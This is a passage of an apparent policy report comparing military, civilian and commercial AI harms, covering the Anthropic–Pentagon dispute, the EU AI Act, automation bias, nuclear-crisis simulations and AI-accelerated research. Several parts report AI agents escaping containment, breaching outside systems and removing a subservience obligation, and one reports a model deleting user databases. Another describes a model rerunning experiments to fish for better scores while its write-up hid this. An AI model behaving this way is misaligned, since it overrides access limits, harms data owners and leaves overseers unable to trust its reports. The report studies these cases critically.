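Anthropic replied that it had no such control. It could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new version first. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic believed the government was punishing it for its public statements about AI safety.

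### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief to the appeals court in Washington. The company therefore had to challenge the designations in different courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue there concerns the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, but the government had conceded by then that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. The day after the date on the designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its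 own suppliers, but she blocked the government-wide ban and the order against contractors.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. In the opinion, as summarised in The Next Web's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions on regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's concern that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

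Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with hostile states, not with a contractor that openly enforces its terms. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

Katsas points out that a model can refuse a task because of its training, without any action by the company, so Anthropic's lack of access does not rule out refusals. The Pentagon will also need new models every few months, and nobody can be sure how they will behave. But a contract clause permitting all lawful uses would not have changed how Anthropic trained Claude, and another company's model might also refuse a task. The danger of refusals is therefore a better reason to test every model than to exclude one supplier.

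The Pentagon had a good case for buying from a company whose terms it preferred, but a much weaker one for ordering contractors to end all business with Anthropic. Government lawyers retreated from that order in court, where they said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

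Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case it had lost, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

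Even if Anthropic won in court, it would not necessarily regain the lost work. Constantin reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company by September. In June, a presidential memo required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying models that troops depend on. This addresses the Pentagon's concern across all suppliers, but it could delay repairs to a dangerous fault.

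The dispute also showed that one supplier can do little alone to limit military use. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. A company's terms restrict an army only while the army needs that company's product, so lasting limits have to come from law.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most comprehensive AI law, and it imposes stricter duties on riskier uses. Its main risk classes are as follows.

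| Class | Examples | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Social scoring, inferring employees' emotions at work | Nobody may sell or use these systems for such purposes | February 2025 |
| High-risk uses | Recruitment, exam marking, decisions on welfare | Risk management, records and human oversight | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk products | AI in medical devices or lifts | Similar duties, usually as part of product approval | August 2, 2028 |
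| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 in most cases |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No specific duties | |

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents.

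The Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to the dates in the table, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay is 16 months for high-risk uses and a year for products. Starting December 2, 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that create fake nude images of real people without their consent.

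The Act exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but many products also have other buyers. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a police force, the Act covers the police's use. If a border agency later adopts an army's surveillance software, the Act applies from then on, although the army's test records may be secret.

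For now, the exclusion makes less difference than it appears to, because most of the duties that armed forces are exempt from do not yet apply to employers or welfare agencies either. The difference will grow in December 2027 if the EU keeps to its new timetable.

EU defence procurement rules let governments exclude a supplier they consider a security risk, and the supplier can seek a review of that decision. Constantin therefore slightly overstates the case in arguing that a dispute like Anthropic's could not take the same form in Europe, where a company that refused a military use would have no designation to challenge and would rely on its contract.

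### American policy on autonomous weapons

The United States has no comparable general law on AI, but the Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The January 2023 version requires that these weapons be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

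The word "lawful" mattered so much in the contract dispute because American policy permits lethal autonomous weapons under certain conditions. A contract for all lawful uses would therefore have permitted something that Anthropic considered unsafe. The directive is also an internal policy, which the Pentagon can change without a vote in Congress.

Decision-support systems such as Maven are not autonomous weapons if a person authorises each strike. An army can therefore process thousands of AI-generated targets a day without the directive's special reviews. The laws of war still require commanders to distinguish combatants from civilians, and not to attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. But these laws do not specify how accurate a target recommendation must be, or how long someone must spend checking it.

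### The talks at the United Nations

International bodies also tend to separate military AI from the rest. When the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025, it limited the panel's work to non-military matters. The panel can't assess how reliably a model identifies targets, even though it can assess how reliably the same model identifies objects in hospital scans. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI also excludes national defence.

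Governments discuss autonomous weapons under a different UN agreement, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. After more than ten years of talks, its members agreed in Geneva on November 21, 2026, to develop rules within two years. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed making the rules binding, and the agreement left that question open. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes the chair describing the next step as drafting an international instrument.

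All 128 member states of the convention must agree to any rules, so a single state can block them. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Even if all 98 belong to the convention, they make up only about three quarters of its members. In Geneva, some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

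Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did when they banned landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might bind many countries but few of the largest arms producers. Members would also have trouble verifying compliance, since a drone with a human pilot can look the same as one that chooses its own targets.

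### One model under different rules

If a company sells a general-purpose model in Europe and also lets anyone download it, the rules that apply depend on who uses the model and for what.

| Use of the model | Main rules | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer offers it to the public | AI Act duties for general-purpose models | The European Commission |
| An employer sorts job applications with it | Employment and data protection law now, high-risk duties from December 2027 | National regulators and courts |
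| A company builds it into a diagnostic device | Medical device law now, AI Act duties from August 2028 | Certification bodies and regulators |
| A European army uses it to propose targets | The contract, the laws of war and the army's own policy | Mainly the army and its government |
| A foreign army downloads and adapts it | The licence, the laws of war and that army's policy | Almost nobody outside that army |

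A developer still has its duties after an army buys its model, because the civilian version is still on the market. But those duties concern the model as the developer released it. If the army adds its own data and connects the model to drones, the developer may know nothing about the finished system. It also cannot report an incident that the army keeps secret.

There are good reasons for separate military rules. EU treaties leave national security to the member states. An enemy could use a public register of military AI to choose targets, and reports of failures to learn how to deceive a system. Civilian safety rules are meant to prevent products from killing anyone, which makes no sense for weapons, so the EU's legislators considered international law the better framework for lethal force. A country that accepted strict limits might also be at a disadvantage against one that did not.

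These reasons apply much more to weapons than to the rest of an army's work. An army might use AI to sort recruits' applications, as companies do, and a biased system could unfairly reject people in either case. Under the AI Act, applicants for civilian jobs will be able to ask for an explanation when such a system plays a large part in their rejection. An army could usually give recruits the same explanation without revealing anything useful to an enemy.

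## How the harms differ from one domain to another

The law treats military and civilian AI differently partly because their failures do different kinds of damage. Five questions help compare these failures: whom they harm, how badly, how soon anyone notices, whether anyone can undo the damage, and who pays for it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, collects similar questions from earlier research. Chin also distinguishes harm to the people involved in an activity from harm to outsiders, which economists call an external cost.

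| Domain | Whom it harms | How badly | How soon it shows | Can anyone undo it? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Mostly customers | Lost time, money or data | Usually within days | Often, with a refund or a backup | The customer, sometimes the seller |
| Civilian | Patients, road users, people who depend on an agency | Injury, death, debt or lost rights | At once for a crash, years for some wrong decisions | Money can be repaid, but health often cannot be restored | The victim first, then an insurer, a hospital or the state |
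| Military | Civilians near the fighting, soldiers on both sides | Death, and possibly a wider war | Sometimes never in public | Rarely | The victims and taxpayers |

A commercial AI failure in July 2026 affected customers around the world. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted files and whole databases without its users' consent, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A missing database is hard to overlook. A firm with a recent backup could restore its data quickly, but one without a backup might have lost years of records.

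People notice some civilian harms much sooner than others. A robotaxi crash is obvious to everyone at the scene, whereas Australia took about three years to stop issuing unlawful welfare debts. Refunding the money could not undo the hardship people had already been through.

A useful example of military harm predates modern AI. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which had a computerised combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The world learned of it the same day because an airliner can't disappear unnoticed. The United States agreed only in 1996 to compensate the victims' families, with taxpayers' money. A mistaken strike on a house attracts far less attention, and the victims may never learn why their house was targeted.

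Some uses don't fit the pattern of their domain. An army can easily correct an error in its payroll software, while a small shop that loses its customer records may have to close.

### Why faster decisions can do more harm

Expected harm is the average amount of harm that a system does over a period. It is the product of four quantities:

H = N × e × u × s

Here N is the number of times people use the system, e is its error rate, u is the share of errors that nobody catches in time, and s is the average severity of an uncaught error.

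Suppose a system is wrong 1% of the time and 20 people each spend eight hours a day checking its decisions, for a total of 9,600 minutes. Suppose also that they catch fewer errors when they have less time for each decision. The error and detection rates below are invented.

| Decisions a day | Errors a day | Time to check each decision | Share of errors caught | Uncaught errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
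| 100 | 1 | 96 minutes | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.6 minutes | 70% | 3 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 1.9 minutes | 30% | 35 |

The system is equally accurate at all three speeds. But 50 times as many decisions lead to 350 times as many uncaught errors, because the system makes more errors and the staff catch a smaller share of them. To get back to 0.1 uncaught errors a day at the highest speed, the developers would have to cut the error rate from 1% to about 0.003%. Even if the staff caught 90% of errors at every speed, there would be 50 times as many uncaught errors.

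The domains differ most in s, the harm from each uncaught error. If a shopping assistant gives 10 million answers a day, 1% are wrong, and customers miss half of the errors and lose $2 each time, the daily harm is $100,000, spread over 50,000 people. If a targeting system makes 35 uncaught errors a day, it could kill 35 people or more. The formula leaves out benefits, so a faster system may be worthwhile if its correct decisions save enough lives or money.

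### External costs and secrecy in war

Sullivan, the West Point law teacher, argues that armed forces lack the pressures that make other organisations fix their mistakes. Judges notice when a chatbot invents legal citations, and applicants sue when a hiring tool discriminates. The taxpayers who pay for an army's errors and the civilians harmed by them have much less power to make the army stop making them.

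By contrast, Sullivan writes that no government seems eager to let comparable AI systems distribute civil benefits, because it would suffer the consequences if they failed. Australia's welfare scheme suggests that this contrast is too sharp, although the scheme did not use modern AI. Those who use a system can leave others to bear the harm wherever the people harmed have no easy way to leave, complain or sue, and war is an extreme case.

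Military errors are also hard to count. Even the army may not know who was in a building it bombed, and analysts tend to interpret unclear evidence as confirming what they already believed. Secrecy makes counting even harder for outsiders. In American courts, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence, and the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy has classified annexes on "special initiatives". Outsiders trying to apply the harm formula to a targeting system therefore usually know neither its error rate nor how many errors the staff catch.

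An army may not know these figures for a new battlefield either. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a targeting model trained on images of forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Commanders who had seen it do well in tests might trust it too much.

Sullivan's third argument would apply even if a targeting system never made a mistake. Commanders weigh civilian harm against military advantage for each strike separately, not for the whole campaign. Suppose every strike is lawful and an average of one civilian dies for every two strikes. Ten strikes would kill about five civilians, and 1,000 would kill about 500. AI could therefore greatly increase civilian deaths by finding more targets, even if every strike met the legal standard.

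The military advantage of each strike may shrink as an army works down its target list, which limits this argument. Destroying an enemy's only command post matters more than killing its thousandth foot soldier, so the law should permit less civilian harm in the later strikes. That protects civilians only if commanders lower their estimates of the advantage, and outsiders can't see those estimates.

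### The dispute over Israel's targeting systems

The best-known evidence concerns two systems Israel has used in Gaza. Lavender helps identify people as suspected militants, and Habsora, or the Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The jump to 100 targets a day that Sullivan cites refers to targets the army identified, not those it struck.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli military's Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would mean it wrongly marked as many as 3,700 people. They also said staff often spent only about 20 seconds on a target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that analysts use to cross-check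 intelligence.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the claim that staff had only seconds to decide is "likely incorrect". Relying on a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept.

If they are right, more of the responsibility lies with commanders, but the harm is not necessarily smaller. Suppose a system's confidence scores are accurate. A commander who lowers the required score from 95% to 80% then raises the chance of hitting the wrong person in the riskiest strikes from 5% to 20%, even though the software hasn't changed.

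Neither account establishes how many people Israel killed because of an AI error. To find out, investigators would need the system's recommendations, the records of who approved each strike and independent evidence about the victims. The systems' performance is still, as Sullivan puts it, "unknown and hotly debated".

### How often people follow a machine's bad advice

Armies usually respond to worries about AI errors by keeping a person in charge of the final decision. This helps only if the person catches the errors. People may trust a machine more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or reject advice they have good reason to follow (algorithm aversion).

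*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both tendencies on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some participants also heard that the adviser had been tested extensively, while others heard that it was still being tested.

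Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Those who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching after advice from an algorithm. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

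The result is stronger evidence about trust than about errors, because someone who switches may be correcting a mistake. Also, the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves, members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of all trials, including those where the advice was correct, and cadets did so in 3.9%. In trials with incorrect advice, the chance of following it was about 18% for the public and 8% for cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

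At those rates, if a system made 50 errors a day, the public would accept nine and the cadets four. Real staff might accept more. The participants had to answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst who starts from a list of machine-made targets may never form an independent opinion. The cadets were also fresh volunteers doing a short exercise. The two groups were studied three years apart, and AI changed rapidly in that time. Kahn and colleagues can't tell whether training, the choice of who attends West Point or something else explains the difference between the groups.

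Making a system more accurate does not necessarily reduce the expected harm. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate. If developers halve the error rate but staff become twice as likely to miss the remaining errors, e × u stays the same and so does the expected harm.

### Whether better information can save civilians

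People can also do harm by ignoring a machine. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same share as the public. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the Vincennes correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted its own mistaken judgement and shot it down. The 290 people on board would probably have lived if the crew had trusted the computer.

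AI could prevent many such mistakes. Sullivan cites military research that attributes about half of all incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. If AI halved these errors and changed nothing else, it would reduce incidents per strike by a quarter. But if the army then increased its strikes by more than a third, the total number of incidents would rise.

An army can use the time that AI saves to attack more targets or to examine each target more carefully. Kahn and colleagues report that Maven allowed 20 people in one American unit to match a targeting team that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Commanders could assign some of the freed staff to check for civilians near a target. AI could therefore plausibly make war less deadly for civilians, but that depends on how commanders use it, and they have a strong incentive to attack more targets.

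### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Advice from AI could do much more harm if it helped start or widen a war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but leaders and their staff might still ask a language model to assess a crisis or list their options. Researchers have used simulations to learn what language models might recommend.

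In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew about the replacement.

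Both sides made nuclear threats or other nuclear signals in 95% of the games. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases were accidents that escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

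GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look much safer.

Payne ran only 21 games, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. The models played assigned characters, one of them inclined to take risks, in a contest that had to have a winner. All the players were models, so the games don't show whether human leaders would have been more careful.

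*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler and much larger test. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and varied the country making the decision and some of the wording. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each of the resulting 9,514 multiple-choice questions five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

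Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation. When threats to use them are included, the share ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. This combined share averaged 31% when the models were advising North Korea and 10% when they were advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect the countries' real policies, so it isn't necessarily a bias.

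Both studies tested GPT-5.2, but it looks far more dangerous in Payne's, partly because each game contains many decisions. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn, it would have about a 28% chance of doing so at least once in 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games. That is still well below 64%, so the setting must also matter.

In the larger study, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An adviser who asked only once could wrongly assume that the model would always give the same answer. As Jensen and colleagues note, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

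Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers for comparison. The fixed options also left out things a real adviser could do, such as suggesting private talks or asking for more information. Developers have released newer models since these tests. The simulations are good evidence that small changes in the setting can change a model's advice, but poor evidence of how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war.

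### Errors that nobody can see from one case

Commercial losses are usually easier to notice and repay. A shopper who receives the wrong item can see the mistake, complain and send the item back, but a person whom software has wrongly turned down for a job or a benefit may know only the result.

Even a serious bias can be invisible in a single case. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 12% of qualified women. Researchers would need records of about 3,800 qualified applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. An applicant has only their own record, while the employer or software company may have thousands but little reason to examine them.

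Hidden errors are particularly harmful when they affect later decisions. A false fraud warning can stay in a person's file, and the next official may treat it as independent evidence. Even if the agency corrects the original mistake, it may not find everyone who relied on it.

### When many organisations use the same model

Competition protects people less when competitors share a model, because someone rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the others. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is one in 10 billion. If they all use the same model in the same way, the chance is one in ten. Most employers add their own criteria and interviews, so the real chance is between the two.

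Expected harm doesn't capture this danger because it is an average. Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance of losing a day's work to an AI failure in a given year. The average is ten failures a year whether the firms use separate systems or share one model. With separate systems, there would rarely be more than 20 in a year. In the extreme case where any fault in the shared model affects every firm, there would be no failures in 99 years out of 100, and 1,000 on the same day in the remaining year. Technicians and insurers who can cope with ten failures a year might be overwhelmed by 1,000 at once.

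In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting flights, banks and hospitals at the same time. A shared AI model could cause similar failures across domains, since companies, public agencies and armed forces buy from the same few developers.

When an army and businesses share an AI model, one repair can help every user, as with other shared software. The army benefits when businesses find faults, but it may keep the faults it finds secret, which can leave businesses without a repair. Repairs may also reach the army late if it runs its own copy of the model on a closed network.

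### Agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent can act on other computer systems, so a flaw in it can directly cause damage. In 2026 OpenAI found that some of its agents had escaped the closed environments meant to contain them. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) reports that they gained unauthorised access to the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Modal, a cloud company.

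OpenAI began publishing such cases under a new disclosure framework in September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one agent had removed an "obligation to be subservient". OpenAI also introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

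OpenAI disclosed four more cases on October 16, bringing the total to 19. The four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). An agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

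The tendency to go beyond instructions comes from the AI agent, but the severity of the harm depends largely on what the agent can access. An agent that ignores a limit while tidying a test folder wastes a few minutes. The same behaviour can irreversibly expose private information if the agent has access to health records, and it could interrupt an operation if the agent has access to a military network.

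The same precautions therefore help in every domain. Organisations can give an agent access only to what its task requires, keep backups that it cannot change, and require a person's approval before it deletes data or contacts an outside system. Approval works less well when an agent requests it hundreds of times a day, because people then have too little time to check each request, like the reviewers with two minutes per decision.

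### What incident databases leave out

Incident databases are a flawed way to compare domains because a count by sector reflects how often people report failures as well as how often failures happen. The OECD monitor, for example, relies on news articles, so it omits failures that no journalist covers. It also uses AI to decide which events count as incidents and to write the summaries.

Suppose there are 1,000 commercial failures, 200 civilian ones and 50 military ones in a year, and the public hears of 20%, 10% and 2% of them. A database of publicly known failures would then contain 200 commercial cases, 20 civilian cases and one military case. Commercial failures would look 200 times as common as military ones, although they were only 20 times as common. The count would also leave out how many people each failure hurt and how often organisations used the systems without trouble.

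Companies can keep failures out of public records for a while. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it, and that some employees had known for weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes by late September. Many of these may prove harmless, but if even a small share were harmful, they would far outnumber the 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October.

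Companies that disclose more can also look more dangerous. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents that an AI agent found in public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its new models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The companies published different amounts of detail, so the counts don't mean that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often.

Databases also differ in what they count as one incident. The OECD monitor has one entry for all the users whose files GPT-5.6 deleted and another for the breaches at both Hugging Face and Modal. If a hospital and a retailer each reported a loss from the same flaw, a database could count the flaw twice.

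Better records would make it possible to compare harms between domains. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and which records developers should keep for investigators. Organisations would also have to report how often they used each system, how many errors their staff caught and how badly the uncaught errors hurt people. Armed forces could give these figures to a security-cleared auditor without publishing their targets.

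## What the idea of a single AI race explains and what it hides

AI reaches offices, hospitals and armies at different speeds and causes different harms in each, yet the US government describes AI development as a single race. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The three officials who signed it expect the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" to set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, and they compare the competition to the space race.

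The plan does not treat having the best models as enough. It calls slow adoption a bottleneck, particularly in large, established organisations, and names healthcare as an especially slow sector. People who see AI as a single race can therefore accept that hospitals lag today. The disagreement is about whether such lags will still matter when AI is much more capable.

### How a small lead could become decisive

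The three domains increasingly share the same general-purpose models and need the same scarce inputs. According to *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes an estimated 92% of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML supplies almost all the machines that print those chips' circuits. A country with the most chips and researchers could improve its weapons, medicine and office software at the same time.

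Some writers expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls one version of this view the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI will eventually do most AI research, so progress will no longer depend on human researchers. The first country to reach that point will pull further ahead, because its better models will build still better ones. It will then use them to design weapons and run automated factories, until it can easily disable its rivals' forces, perhaps including their nuclear missiles.

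Simple arithmetic shows how a few months could matter so much. Suppose that the length of task a model can complete first doubles in d months, and that each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

T(n) = d(1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

If d is 4 and q is 0.8, the doublings would take less than 20 months in total, no matter how many there are. The table compares a leader with a follower who is on the same path but six months behind.

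| Months since the leader started | Leader's tasks, if every doubling takes 4 months | Leader's tasks, if each doubling is 20% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 times as long as the follower's | 3 times as long |
| 14 | 2.8 times | 9 times |
| 18 | 2.8 times | 74 times |

The follower is never more than six months behind, and it reaches every level the leader reached. Acceleration therefore makes a lead permanent only if the leader does something irreversible in those months, such as disarming the follower, or stops the follower from progressing. The example also assumes that nothing slows the acceleration and that the follower cannot copy the leader, though in reality some copying is likely. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

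### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

METR estimated in November 2026 that one company, Anthropic, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewing internal performance data, computing use and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. The team is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which would mean that without AI's help the pace would have risen by about a fifth instead of doubling.

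The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from a 1.1-fold to a 2.9-fold increase in pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check the evidence that Anthropic redacted to avoid helping other developers, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

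*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates by naive extrapolation that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this, which the company crosses when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Days later, on November 10, Anthropic agreed, but based its judgement on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models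 from mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, although METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### Evidence that AI cannot yet replace researchers

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a new training technique on their own (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Researchers gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, then compared the results with a technique that people had recently published and that neither model had seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

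Adjusted for how much it slowed training, Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither model's write-up made this clear, so people had to check everything. Two newer models still could not match the human technique's results, although they had probably learned about it in training.

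These findings are compatible with METR's, because AI can speed up researchers without replacing them. If AI does a share f of the work in almost no time and the rest takes as long as before, research becomes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so automating half of the work doubles the pace and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. Anthropic could have doubled its pace with models that write code and run experiments while people choose the ideas and judge the results. To become ten times as fast, it would need models that can also do most of the choosing and judging, which the models in Epoch AI's test did badly. But the test covered only one technique, and newer models have already replaced the two models that had not seen that technique.

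### What faster research leaves unchanged

A similar limit applies outside the laboratory. Suppose a medical tool takes one year of AI research and then five years of product development, trials and adoption. Doubling the speed of research cuts the total from six years to five and a half, and even instant research would cut it only to five. If a tool for finding software flaws takes a year of research and one month to put into use, doubling the speed of research cuts the total from 13 months to seven.

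Believers in the dominance doctrine can reply that superintelligence would shorten the later steps as well, by designing better trials or building factories with robots. This is plausible for some steps, but a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, unless regulators accept earlier signs of success. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes superintelligence seriously, but also acknowledges the sceptics' point that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

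### Rival accounts of the competition

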